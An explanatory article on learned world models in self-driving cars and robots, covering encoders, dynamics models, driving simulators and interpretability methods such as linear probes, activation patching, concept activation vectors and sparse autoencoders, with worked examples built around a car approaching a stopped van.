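# What robots and self-driving cars represent internally: reading, comparing and sharing learned world models

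## What is a learned world model, and where do robots and cars keep one?

A world model is a learned model that predicts changes in the surroundings of an agent, such as a robot arm or self-driving car, usually given the agent's own actions. It is normally a neural network that engineers train on recorded video, sensor readings and control commands. Given current camera images and a proposed action, such as braking, it predicts what comes next, either as new images or as a compact code that represents them.

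People use the term "world model" loosely. Companies now sell video generators, 3D environments for virtual roaming and models that predict the effects of actions as world models, according to Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test for Level 4 Autonomous* (2026). *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) attributes part of the confusion to a shift in usage. Traditionally, a world model was an explicit component that engineers trained to predict future observations or future internal states and could run forward on its own. More recent authors also speak of implicit world models, meaning predictive knowledge inside a network that has no separate component for it. For robots and cars, the implicit case of most interest is a network trained only to choose actions.

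### A car, a stopped van and a list of numbers

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second along a narrow street, and a delivery van is stopped 40 metres ahead. Each camera image reaches the car's computer as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for the colours. A neural network turns these numbers into a driving decision in a series of steps called layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes on the results, called activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The activations change with every image, so those for a van at 30 metres differ from those for a van at 40.

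The list of activations at a given layer is the network's latent representation of the scene at that layer. It is called "latent", meaning hidden, because nobody decided in advance what each number should stand for, and none of them carries a label such as "distance to van". *Latent-WAM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving network that takes in three camera images of 224 by 448 pixels each, which hold about 903,000 numbers. The network reduces them to 48 lists of 256 numbers, roughly 12,300 in all, and adds one list for the car's speed, acceleration and driving command. Any information about the van that the later layers use must be contained in these lists.

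A policy is the network or rule that turns observations into actions. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, the policy is written π(a|s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. A driving policy usually outputs a planned path. Latent-WAM's policy produces several candidate paths for the next four seconds, each a series of positions and headings, and selects the one that matches the navigation command. On the street with the van, a path might stop behind the van or go around it. Driving researchers call the vehicle that the network controls the "ego vehicle".

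Older self-driving software divides this work among separate modules for perception, prediction and planning. Wang Liang, a chief architect at the Chinese company Baidu, said at a company event that errors compound from one module to the next, Gasgoo reports. End-to-end driving replaces the modules with one learned network that turns sensor data into a planned path. Tesla uses this approach, with a network trained on video of human driving, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. Robotics has a similar design, the vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction ("put the cup on the shelf") and outputs motor commands. Some driving networks have the same form.

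### Encoder and dynamics

A latent world model has two parts. The encoder, h, condenses the observations o and the actions a up to the present moment t into a latent state z:

zₜ = h(o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

The dynamics model, f, takes this state and the next action and predicts the state that will follow:

ẑₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, aₜ)

The hat marks a prediction. Let one step last one second, and let zₜ be the code for the van at 40 metres. If the action is to hold speed, a perfect f returns the code that the encoder would produce for a van at 30 metres. If the action is to brake at 4 metres per second squared, it returns the code for a van at 32 metres and a car that has slowed to 6 metres per second. Feeding each prediction back into f with another action produces a rollout, a forecast several steps long. The rollout for holding speed reaches the van at the fourth step, while the one for braking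 ends with the car at rest 27.5 metres short of it. A planner that compares the two can reject holding speed without trying it. Because each step starts from the previous prediction, errors can build up, and how fast they do so in real systems has to be measured.

The latest image often lacks information the model needs. If a pedestrian steps behind the van, the next frame doesn't show her. Oh therefore includes a recurrent state, a memory that the model updates at every step from the previous memory, latent state and action. Both the encoder and the dynamics model take this memory as input. Oh's dynamics model also returns a probability distribution over next states, since the van may stay where it is or pull out, and sampling from it repeatedly gives different futures. The last component is a decoder, which turns a latent state back into an image or other observation. It helps in training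 and lets people see what the model predicts, but a rollout in latent space can run without it.

### What training makes the encoder keep

How much the latent state holds about the van depends on the error that training minimises. The oldest method is to train the model to reconstruct its input. *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving model from the British company Wayve whose first component compresses 24 video frames into 384 times fewer numbers, then rebuilds the frames from them. Training penalises, among other things, differences between the rebuilt pixels and the originals. This encourages the encoder to keep the lettering on the van's doors, whether or not it matters for driving, because the lettering takes up pixels.

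Prediction in latent space removes that pressure. The error is the difference between the predicted code ẑₜ₊₁ and the code an encoder computes from the actual next frame, so the codes can leave out the lettering. But training can collapse, meaning that the encoder returns the same code for every scene, which makes prediction perfect and the code useless. Wang and colleagues guard against this by computing the target codes with a second copy of the encoder, whose weights slowly follow those of the first. *Latent-WAM++* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a penalty called SIGReg, which projects the codes for many scenes onto random directions and compares their distribution along each direction with a bell curve. The comparison uses the distribution's characteristic function, a kind of frequency profile. For a standard bell curve this equals exp(−ω²/2) at frequency ω, which falls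 towards zero as ω grows, but for identical codes its magnitude is 1 at every frequency, so a collapsed encoder always incurs a penalty.

In reinforcement learning, the model also predicts a reward, a number that scores each action. For the car, the reward might be metres of progress minus a large penalty for touching the van. To support this prediction, the encoder must keep the gap to the van but can ignore the colour of its paint. Designers often combine objectives. In GAIA-2, a separate network with 8.4 billion parameters (adjustable weights) is trained on the codes from the reconstruction step. Training blends the true future codes with random noise, and the network learns to predict the difference between the codes and the noise. Once trained, it can turn pure noise into a plausible future, given the past codes and the ego vehicle's actions.

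David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the basic design a widely copied form in 2018. One network compressed the frames of a racing game, another predicted the next compressed frame, and a very small controller steered. For a second game, they trained the controller entirely within the predicted game and then moved it to the real one. Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed the idea into the Dreamer family of agents from 2019 onwards. *GAIA-1* (2023) applied it to city driving by cutting video into discrete tokens and predicting the next one, as language models do with text. According to The Decoder, that model had nine billion parameters and was trained on 4,700 hours of driving in London. By the autumn of 2026, Waymo and Baidu had world models for their robotaxi programmes, and the video company Runway had released Praxis-1, an openly available model that is pre-trained on video and controls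 robot arms. In *Runway*, a sponsored essay, the company's co-chief executive, Germanidis, says it uses video because robot data are scarce and video is practically unlimited.

### Simulators outside the vehicle

The best-known world models from Waymo, Wayve and Baidu generate scenes on which engineers train and test driving software, but do not drive cars themselves. For more than a decade, engineers trained and tested the software by replaying recorded drives. Baidu's objection, as Gasgoo reports it, is that the other road users in a replay follow their recorded paths whatever the car under test does. If new software brakes for the stopped van a second earlier than the recorded car did, the replayed car behind does not react as a real driver would, which makes the test meaningless. Road testing avoids this problem, but a Baidu manager said it takes more than 700,000 kilometres of driving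 for each new version of the driving model. A simulator with learned dynamics can compute a response to the changed action. Baidu launched its own, Apollo World, on 3 November 2026 and says it can generate up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day, The Straits Times reports.

Waymo (2026) built its World Model on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind. The abstract of NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* describes interactive scenes at 24 frames per second that stay consistent for minutes. Waymo trained the model further to produce lidar data (laser distance measurements) as well as camera images. Its engineers can control a scene through driving actions, the layout of roads and road users, or a written prompt. They can take a recorded drive in which the Waymo car yielded and generate what would have happened if it had kept going. They can also generate events the fleet has almost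 never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. The announcement shows many such clips but gives no measurements of how closely they match real traffic.

Wayve has published more about how its models work. GAIA-2 represents the ego vehicle's actions as speed and curvature and other road users as 3D boxes, and it generates up to five camera views at once. An engineer could place a box for the van, set the weather to rain and the country to Germany, and vary only the speed of approach. Wayve designed its 15-billion-parameter successor, GAIA-3 (December 2025), for evaluation. *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports the company's claim that simulated tests closely matched results on the road in early studies. A test simulator needs that agreement, and sharp video doesn't prove it. The survey *World Models*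 (2026) calls it an open question how much photorealistic generation improves planning, beyond supplying extra training data.

### Predictors on board

A world model can also run inside the machine and help it choose actions. TD-MPC2, which Nicklas Hansen and colleagues introduced in 2023, samples many short action sequences at each step, rolls each one forward in latent space and scores it by its predicted reward. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence and starts again. It has no decoder, so it doesn't produce images of the futures it evaluates. Models in the JEPA family (joint-embedding predictive architectures, which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022) also train in latent space. Meta's V-JEPA 2 steers a robot arm by searching for actions whose predicted latent state is close to the encoding of a goal image.

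Dreamer's policy is trained on rollouts and afterwards acts without searching through futures, although the encoder and memory still run because the policy depends on them. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) describes a similar driving system, Think2Drive, whose planner learned from many parallel rollouts in a compact latent space.

A moving car has little time to make predictions on board. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, Epona, a planner that learns through video generation, took 2.00 seconds per decision on a data-centre graphics chip. The car in the example would travel 20 metres in that time, half the distance to the van. Latent-WAM took 0.11 seconds, during which the car would travel about one metre.

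### When only the representation stays in the car

Latent-WAM is fast partly because, unusually, it uses a world model only during training. This dynamics model predicts the latent codes of later frames, along with the car's own speed, acceleration and command. Its prediction errors help train the encoder, changing what the encoder extracts from the images. Latent-WAM discards the dynamics model after training. In the car, the encoder and a small path decoder turn images into a planned path in a single pass, and no component computes where a nearby van will be in two seconds.

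The benefit is measurable but small. On NAVSIM v2, a benchmark of real driving scenes with a composite score for collisions, lane keeping, progress, comfort and other measures, the full system scored 89.3. Without the dynamics model and the prediction of the car's own state, it scored 88.6. Leaving out the step that trains the encoder to match the features of a separate 3D geometry network lowered the score slightly more, to 88.3. The choice of what to predict also mattered, since a version that predicted only the most distant frame scored 88.4, no better than having no world model. Wang and colleagues conclude that the value of latent world modelling comes from the representation it shapes rather than from explicit forecasts. Their figures fit that conclusion but do not settle it, because each variant has only one score and the differences are a point or less. Latent-WAM++ also gives its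 planner only features of the current frame, and it scores 90.1. Zhang and colleagues changed the planner and added data on occupied space at the same time, so the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of prediction.

The location of a world model also determines how engineers can examine it. They can run Waymo's simulator forward and watch the result. On a robot with TD-MPC2, they can compare each predicted state with the one that the encoder computes a moment later. A car with Latent-WAM produces no forecast to check. If its network represents that the van is standing still, or that a pedestrian may step out from behind it, engineers have to look for the evidence in the activations, where it is mixed in with everything else that the encoder extracts. The same is true of policies trained without a prediction objective, which may not contain a world model at all.

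## How can researchers read what a network represents?

Suppose engineers want to know whether a driving network's activations encode the distance to a stopped van. They can record the activations for thousands of scenes in which lidar gives the true distance, and look for a pattern that links the two. They can also change the activations or the camera images and check whether the planned path changes. Most of these methods come from research on language models and image classifiers. Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *One Lens, Many Worlds*, reduce them to three operations: read an activation, overwrite it if needed, and observe an effect.

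### Probes

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. The network itself stays frozen while the probe learns. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the linear probe as

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, and training sets the numbers W and b. The function g converts the result to the form required. It leaves a distance unchanged, and it turns the three scores for "van", "cyclist" and "pedestrian" into probabilities.

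Suppose a layer has only two activations, and in one scene they are h = (10, 5). If the probe has learned the direction w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0, its readout is 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 metres to the van. The probe reads the distance from a weighted sum, and neither activation represents it alone. In a real layer, the sum runs over hundreds or thousands of activations. Researchers then compare the readouts with the true distances in scenes that the probe wasn't trained on. These scenes should come from different drives than the training scenes, because neighbouring frames of one drive are almost identical.

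A linear probe can miss information that a layer contains. If the layer holds the sine and cosine of another car's heading, for example, no weighted sum of the two gives the angle. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network with one or two hidden layers, can recover it. A low score from a linear probe therefore shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at that layer, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes.

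But success with a powerful probe is harder to interpret. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation preserves everything in the input, an expressive enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Such a probe might use the van's outline to work out the distance, as a separate vision network would, even if the driving network never computes that distance. Barez and colleagues therefore advise using the simplest probe that works, and treating a result with caution if only a nonlinear probe finds it.

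### Controls for a probe

One control is to fit the same kind of probe to the raw input. On a straight road a closer van covers more pixels, so the pixels alone may predict distance fairly well. A layer can't hold more information about the scene than the network has received from its sensors, so the comparison measures how much easier the network has made that information to read. If a linear probe is wrong by 6 metres on pixels and by 1 metre on activations, the 5-metre improvement comes from the layers in between.

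Another control uses an untrained copy of the network, with the same layers but random weights. Random layers scramble the pixels without destroying much of the information in them, so a probe can sometimes do well on the untrained network too. The difference in the probe's performance between the trained and untrained networks shows what training added.

Shuffled labels test the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read a word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. The difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task is the probe's selectivity:

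selectivity = real accuracy − control accuracy

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a gap, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. It was slightly more accurate on the real task, but it could also memorise most of the control task. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer was 0.6 points more accurate than its second but 5.4 points less selective.

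Driving scenes have no words to assign random labels to, so researchers have to assign them to something else that a probe could memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem with the reasoning steps of language models, where a step's position helps predict whether it will be useful. One of its controls gives all steps at the same position the same random label. A driving version could assign a random distance to each street in the data, and a probe that predicted these distances well would be recognising streets.

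A weakness of the shuffled-label control is that its accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised network instead of a trained one. This is a reason to report selectivity together with the untrained network's score.

### Interventions: is the information used?

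Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the information can be decoded, and later layers may not use it. Barez and colleagues mention that such information may be left over from earlier processing. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes work in which probes learned to predict properties that did not help with the network's own task.

To find out whether a network uses the distance, researchers change the activations partway through the computation and let the remaining layers run as usual. In the example, they can subtract 4 times the probe direction:

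(10, 5) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (7.6, 1.8)

The readout is now 0.6 × 7.6 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 6 metres, although the camera image hasn't changed. If the planned path now stops sooner, the later layers use information along this direction. If the path stays the same, the test shows only that the distance can be decoded.

The path may stay unchanged because the network holds a second copy of the distance elsewhere, so Barez and colleagues do not accept an unchanged output as proof that the information is unused. If the path does change, the reason might only be that the edit has pushed the activations into a state that no real scene produces. Researchers can check this by making an edit of the same size in another direction. Subtracting 4 × (0.8, −0.6) gives (6.8, 7.4), which is just as far from the original but still reads as 10 metres. If this edit changes the path as much as the first one did, the distance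 direction has no special role.

For a model that makes rollouts, *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a stricter test. The edit must produce the intended rollout as well as change the immediate readout. The result must also differ from the results of no edit, a random edit and an edit towards the wrong target. In a rollout from the edited state, a car travelling at 10 metres per second should reach the van after 0.6 seconds instead of 1.

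Researchers can also remove a direction altogether, a method called amnesic probing:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

This turns (10, 5) into (4, −3), which has a readout of 0. Every scene now has the same readout, so later layers can't use this direction to tell near vans from far ones. But a distance of zero would mean that the car is touching the van, so setting every readout to the average distance would be a fairer test. Removal can also be incomplete or damage other information.

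Researchers call the same kind of edit steering when they use it to change behaviour. They write it as h̃ = h + αv, where v is the direction and α the strength. The direction can come from a probe or from the difference between the average activations in two groups of scenes, such as those where the car brakes and those where it does not. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction found in one dataset may fail in another, and that steering can work through unintended pathways.

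### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces activations with values from another scene. Researchers run the network on a "clean" input, such as a street with the van, and save its activations. They then run it on a "corrupted" input, such as the same street with the van erased, and overwrite one set of activations with the saved values. Challagundla and colleagues measure the effect as a recovery rate:

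recovery = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

Here m is a measure of the output. The car might plan to travel at 2 metres per second with the van present and at 10 with it erased. If patching one layer lowers the planned speed from 10 to 4, the recovery rate is (4 − 10) / (2 − 10) = 0.75. Researchers can repeat this for each layer and image region to trace where information about the van affects the output.

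Researchers can also patch only the part of the activations that the probe reads. Suppose a second scene has activations (26, 18), which the probe reads as 30 metres. Replacing their component along w with the first scene's gives (14, 2). The readout falls to 10 metres, and the rest of the activations stays the same.

Patching has shown that changing information where a probe reads it best may not change the network's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches, trained to count objects. In the middle layers, the patches that contained objects influenced the answer, but a linear probe could read the count from them only weakly. In the final layers, a probe could read the count accurately from these patches, but they no longer affected the output. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found a related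 gap in robot policies. Probes identified the object named in the instruction almost perfectly, but the robots followed the instruction unreliably. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) reports a correlation between probe accuracy and task success, but acknowledges that this doesn't establish whether the network uses the information the probe reads.

### Concept activation vectors

Engineers may also want to ask about things like roadworks or a wet road, for which they have example images but no numerical scale, as they do for distance. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors for such cases. The paper's example uses them to measure how strongly the presence of stripes affects an image classifier's prediction of "zebra".

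For roadworks, researchers would collect images that show roadworks and a random set of other images, then record the activations for both at one layer. They train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the boundary between them and points towards the roadworks side. Up to this point the method is a linear probe with a yes-or-no label. The next step measures how an output, such as the score for slowing down, responds to a very small movement along v:

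S = ∇f(a) · v

In this formula, a stands for the activations for one scene, f is the rest of the network, and ∇f(a) lists how fast the output changes with each activation. The TCAV score (testing with concept activation vectors) is the share of scenes in which S is positive. If the network plans to slow down in 200 scenes and S is positive in 150 of them, the score is 0.75. A statistical test compares this score with those of vectors made from random images. The score counts only the sign of the effect. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) measures its size by moving the activations along the vector and recording how far the prediction shifts.

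A vector's label may not describe what the vector encodes. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, tested this on photographs and on synthetic images in which they controlled the objects' colour, shape, texture and position. They found that one vector can encode several concepts. A "roadworks" vector, for example, might partly encode the colour orange. In a skin cancer classifier, this entanglement made some results impossible to interpret, and the choice of negative images substantially changed what a vector meant. A vector can also depend on position, so that it means "stripes on the left" when the researcher intended "stripes". Vectors for the same concept in different layers can also affect the output differently. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing vectors at several layers, comparing those of related concepts and checking for dependence on position.

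### Counterfactual inputs

Researchers can also change the input instead of the activations. If two images differ only in whether the van is present, the van causes any difference in the planned path. This test doesn't require access to the network's internals or an edit that might produce impossible activations. It doesn't show where the network holds information about the van, but using the same two images as the clean and corrupted inputs for patching can help locate it.

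It is hard to produce pairs of images that differ in only one way. Moving a van 10 metres closer also changes its apparent size, its shadow and the part of the street it hides. Simulators such as GAIA-2 make these pairs easier to produce, but a network may react to flaws in the generated images instead of the intended change.

With a world model that takes actions, researchers can run different actions from the same scene and compare the rollouts. Each rollout could look realistic on its own but contradict another. For instance, the car might stop as though the road were dry when it brakes, but slide as though the road were icy when it swerves. *OneWorld* (2026) measured such contradictions in three simulated environments. It separated the physical error of each rollout from the extra error that appeared when all rollouts from one start had to share the same physical properties, and concluded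 that judging rollouts one at a time can miss these contradictions.

### Sparse autoencoders

With all of these methods, researchers find only what they thought to look for. A probe for distance doesn't show whether the network also represents the van's door opening. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few of them. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable thing.

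Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use a version called TopK:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder, W_enc, gives every feature a score for the activations x. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder, W_dec, rebuilds the activations from the features that remain, and b is a learned offset. Training minimises the reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations.

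An SAE might have a dictionary of three directions, (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (−1, 0), used in both the encoder and decoder, with b = 0. For the activations (10, 5), the scores are 10, 11 and −10. With k = 1, only the second feature stays active. The reconstruction is 11 × (0.8, 0.6) = (8.8, 6.6), and the loss is 1.2² + 1.6² = 4. The distance direction is in the dictionary but stays inactive, because another direction reconstructs these activations better and the loss does not reward features for matching human concepts.

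Many features may never become active, and these "dead features" waste space in the dictionary. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead features when they took no countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE, which had 16 million features and was trained on activations from GPT-4, by starting the encoder as a mirror image of the decoder and adding a second loss that makes dead features reconstruct what the active ones miss. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same second loss but counts a feature as dead after it goes unselected for 1,000 tokens (pieces of text), whereas Gao and colleagues waited for 10 million. Rates of dead features from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

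A common way to measure an SAE's quality is to replace the activations with its reconstruction and check how well the network still performs. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* compares this with deleting the activations, and calculates how much of the lost performance the reconstruction restores. Deletion does so much damage that a reconstruction can score highly and still leave the network much worse than before. The largest SAE of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2% on such a measure, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used for GPT-4. A driving network's SAE could also score highly and still lose details that matter for the planned path.

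Researchers then have to work out what each feature stands for, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Gao and colleagues warn of an "illusion" of interpretability. Their example is a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scored high because it covered every case where the feature was active, although it also covered many where the feature was inactive. Similarly, researchers could easily label a feature "van" when it responds only to vans with open rear doors. To test a label, they need to look for inputs that fit it but don't activate the feature.

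Features can also change when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random start. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half stay the same, though frequent and clear ones tend to be stable. A specific feature may also activate in place of a general one. For example, a "vehicle" feature might not activate for vans because a "van" feature does, so the "vehicle" feature would be an unreliable vehicle detector. For a concept that researchers can already label, a probe is the more direct tool, and *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which SAE features did not consistently beat simple linear methods at such tasks.

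Researchers can also combine the two methods. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used an SAE to break a probe down into features. The probe read whether a language model's activations represented a statement as true or false. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The researchers could not tell from the probe's weights alone which features the model used, so they had to intervene to find out.

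### Which methods fit which world model?

The parts of a world model determine where researchers can see the effect of an edit. Challagundla and colleagues built an open-source tool, WorldModelLens, around this fact. Every model it supports must have an encoder, a dynamics model, a starting state and a way to sample latent states. Optional parts include a decoder, a reward predictor and a policy, and each model declares which it has. The table applies this scheme to four models. PlaNet is a predecessor of Dreamer that plans by search, and I-JEPA is an image model that predicts the codes of hidden parts of a picture from the visible parts.

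| Model | Optional parts | Where an edit can show its effect | What researchers cannot do directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Decoder, reward, end of episode, policy, value estimate | Predicted images, rewards and chosen actions | – |
| PlaNet | Decoder, reward | Predicted images and rewards | Read actions from a policy network |
| TD-MPC2 | Reward, policy, value estimate | Predicted rewards and chosen actions | View a predicted image |
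| I-JEPA | None | Predicted latent codes | View a predicted image or compare actions |

Probes and SAEs need only activations, so they work on all four. If a model has no decoder, researchers can't view the future it predicts, but they can apply a probe to the predicted latent state to estimate the distance to the van. If a model doesn't take actions as input, they can't use it to predict what would happen if the car braked, but they can still edit the image or the activations.

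WorldModelLens can also start a rollout from any latent state, or replay a recorded sequence with chosen activations overwritten, which shows how an edit changes the model's own forecast. Another of its measures, surprise, compares the latent state that the model predicted with the one that the encoder computes once the next frame arrives:

surpriseₜ = D_KL(q(z | oₜ, sₜ₋₁) ‖ p(z | sₜ))

Here p is the predicted distribution over latent codes, q is the distribution after the model receives observation oₜ, and s is the model's memory. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p and q are identical and grows as they differ. If the stopped van suddenly pulls out, surprise should rise, so researchers could use it to find a moment worth examining without any labels. Latent-WAM has no dynamics model in the car, so it provides neither rollouts nor surprise, but researchers can still probe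 its encoder and check whether edits change the planned path.

So far, Challagundla and colleagues have demonstrated the tool in depth only on I-JEPA. They compared attention weights, which set how strongly one image patch draws on another, with a gradient-based estimate of how much each patch contributed to the prediction. The two rankings agreed weakly at best, and in three of four layers the correlation was indistinguishable from zero or negative. A map of attention weights is therefore a poor guide to what a network relies on, although patching would need to confirm the gradient-based estimate. Attaching the tool without using it added about 12% to the time per step, and recording every activation made each step 6.7 times as long. The software is still an early version, and some of its supported models are re-implementations without the original trained weights, so analyses of them may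 not describe the published models.

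## Which physical facts can be read from models that predict the world?

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from earlier moves. They found that probes could recover the positions of the discs from its activations, although it had never received a picture of the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues then showed that a linear probe was enough if the discs were labeled "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

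Othello-GPT received exact moves as input, whereas a model that predicts video must first find the objects in the pixels. Researchers have begun to check which facts about those objects the model's activations contain.

### A ball and a paddle in two Atari models

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two world models that simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each 64-by-64-pixel frame into a 4-by-4 grid of codes, and a transformer predicts the next codes. Like GAIA-2, DIAMOND generates the next frame from noise, using a network that narrows to a bottleneck in the middle.

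Zhang recorded the activations for 10,000 frames of each game and took the true positions from the console's memory. The score for each probe is

R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does worse than guessing the average scores below 0. The table gives the Breakout results for each model's best layer.

| Probe reads from | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Game score |
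|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the game score reveal little about the models, because a probe can read both from the pixels. The ball is more informative because the pixel probe fails on it. However, the pixel probe's values for the ball are so far below zero that they suggest overfitting, so the comparison may exaggerate how much the models add. In Pong, which has no bricks, linear probes located the ball with an R² of 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND.

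Most of this information is present before IRIS makes any prediction. Its image compressor alone gives an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer raises this by only 0.02. Zhang suggests that the transformer handles motion instead, which a probe for single frames can't assess. A probe for the ball's velocity would have tested this, but Zhang decoded only positions and scores.

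Zhang describes both models as approximately linear, but this description fits IRIS better than DIAMOND. At one of DIAMOND's later layers, the linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position and the nonlinear probe scored 0.91. At the bottleneck, their scores differed by only 0.04.

To test whether IRIS uses the probe directions, Zhang pushed the activations at a middle layer along them and measured the change in the predicted codes. Larger pushes changed the predictions more, with a correlation of about 0.97. This is weak evidence, since larger pushes in almost any direction would probably do the same, and Zhang reports no random direction for comparison. KL divergence, the measure used, gives only the size of the change, so the predicted ball may not have moved to where the edit placed it. At a push strength of 40, the divergence was 0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the paddle.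 Overwriting the code for the region that shows the game score and bricks produced a divergence above 1.

Zhang also examined IRIS's 40 attention heads, each of which computes its own set of attention weights. The four most selective heads concentrated on different regions of the grid, which Zhang interprets as a division of labour for tracking the objects. These results are averages over many frames, so they show only that a head favours a region. Showing that a head follows the moving ball would require a frame-by-frame test.

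### Speed before direction

V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 learn from ordinary video by filling in hidden parts of a clip. V-JEPA 2 predicts the latent codes of the missing parts, and VideoMAE-v2 predicts their pixels. This difference seems to affect performance on tests of intuitive physics. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido et al., 2025) found that models that predict in latent space scored above chance, even when trained on only one week of unique video. Models that predict pixels came closer to chance.

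Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, examined the encoders of both kinds. They rendered 392 clips of one ball rolling across a plain floor under a fixed overhead camera. The clips combined eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions, and each lasted 0.67 seconds. Linear probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but could read its direction reliably only about a third of the way through the network, in a region Joseph and colleagues call the Physics Emergence Zone.

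The delay seems to occur because direction starts out as a local signal. The encoder divides each clip into small patches, and in the early layers each patch holds only a fragment of the information, tied to its place in the frame. In the large, 24-layer version of V-JEPA 2, this changes sharply between layers 7 and 8. From then on, single patches carry the direction, and a probe trained on one half of the frame also works on the other half. In the delivery van example, the code for "moving left" would no longer depend on where the van appeared in the image.

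Acceleration was also readable early. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the encoder doesn't have to work out velocity first, as a physics simulation would. Their clips can't quite establish this, because the probe could have succeeded by reading the ball's average speed. Each accelerating ball started from rest under a constant force, so a ball with greater acceleration also travelled further. It covered about 0.4 metres at 2 metres per second squared, and 2.2 metres at 10.

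On CLEVRER, a set of rendered videos with several moving objects, the same change appeared at the same depth, but the results were much weaker. R² for the velocity of individual objects did not exceed about 0.35, compared with 0.97 for direction in the single-ball clips.

### Why direction takes dozens of dimensions

An angle doesn't fit well on a single scale. Headings of 359° and 1° are almost the same, but they would be at opposite ends. The encoder avoids this with units that each prefer one direction. Joseph and colleagues describe the activation of a unit as

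y = β₀ + β₁ cos θ + β₂ sin θ

where θ is the ball's direction and the β values are fitted for each unit. The activation is highest at the preferred direction and falls smoothly as the ball turns away from it. Together, the units' preferences cover the full circle. Neuroscientists call such an arrangement a population code, and the visual cortex of primates represents motion in a similar way.

If four units prefer right, up, left and down, a ball rolling right might produce the activations (1, 0, −1, 0), and one rolling up (0, 1, 0, −1). Researchers have to change all four activations to turn the first pattern into the second. The direction is an ordinary human concept, although no single unit contains it.

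Two dimensions would be enough for these four units, but the encoder uses many more. Joseph and colleagues trained a probe for direction, removed the part of the activations it used, trained another on the rest, and repeated this until the probes failed. They estimate that direction occupies 40 to 50 dimensions in the Physics Emergence Zone and up to 80 near the output. The clips contained only eight directions, so these estimates may not hold for natural video.

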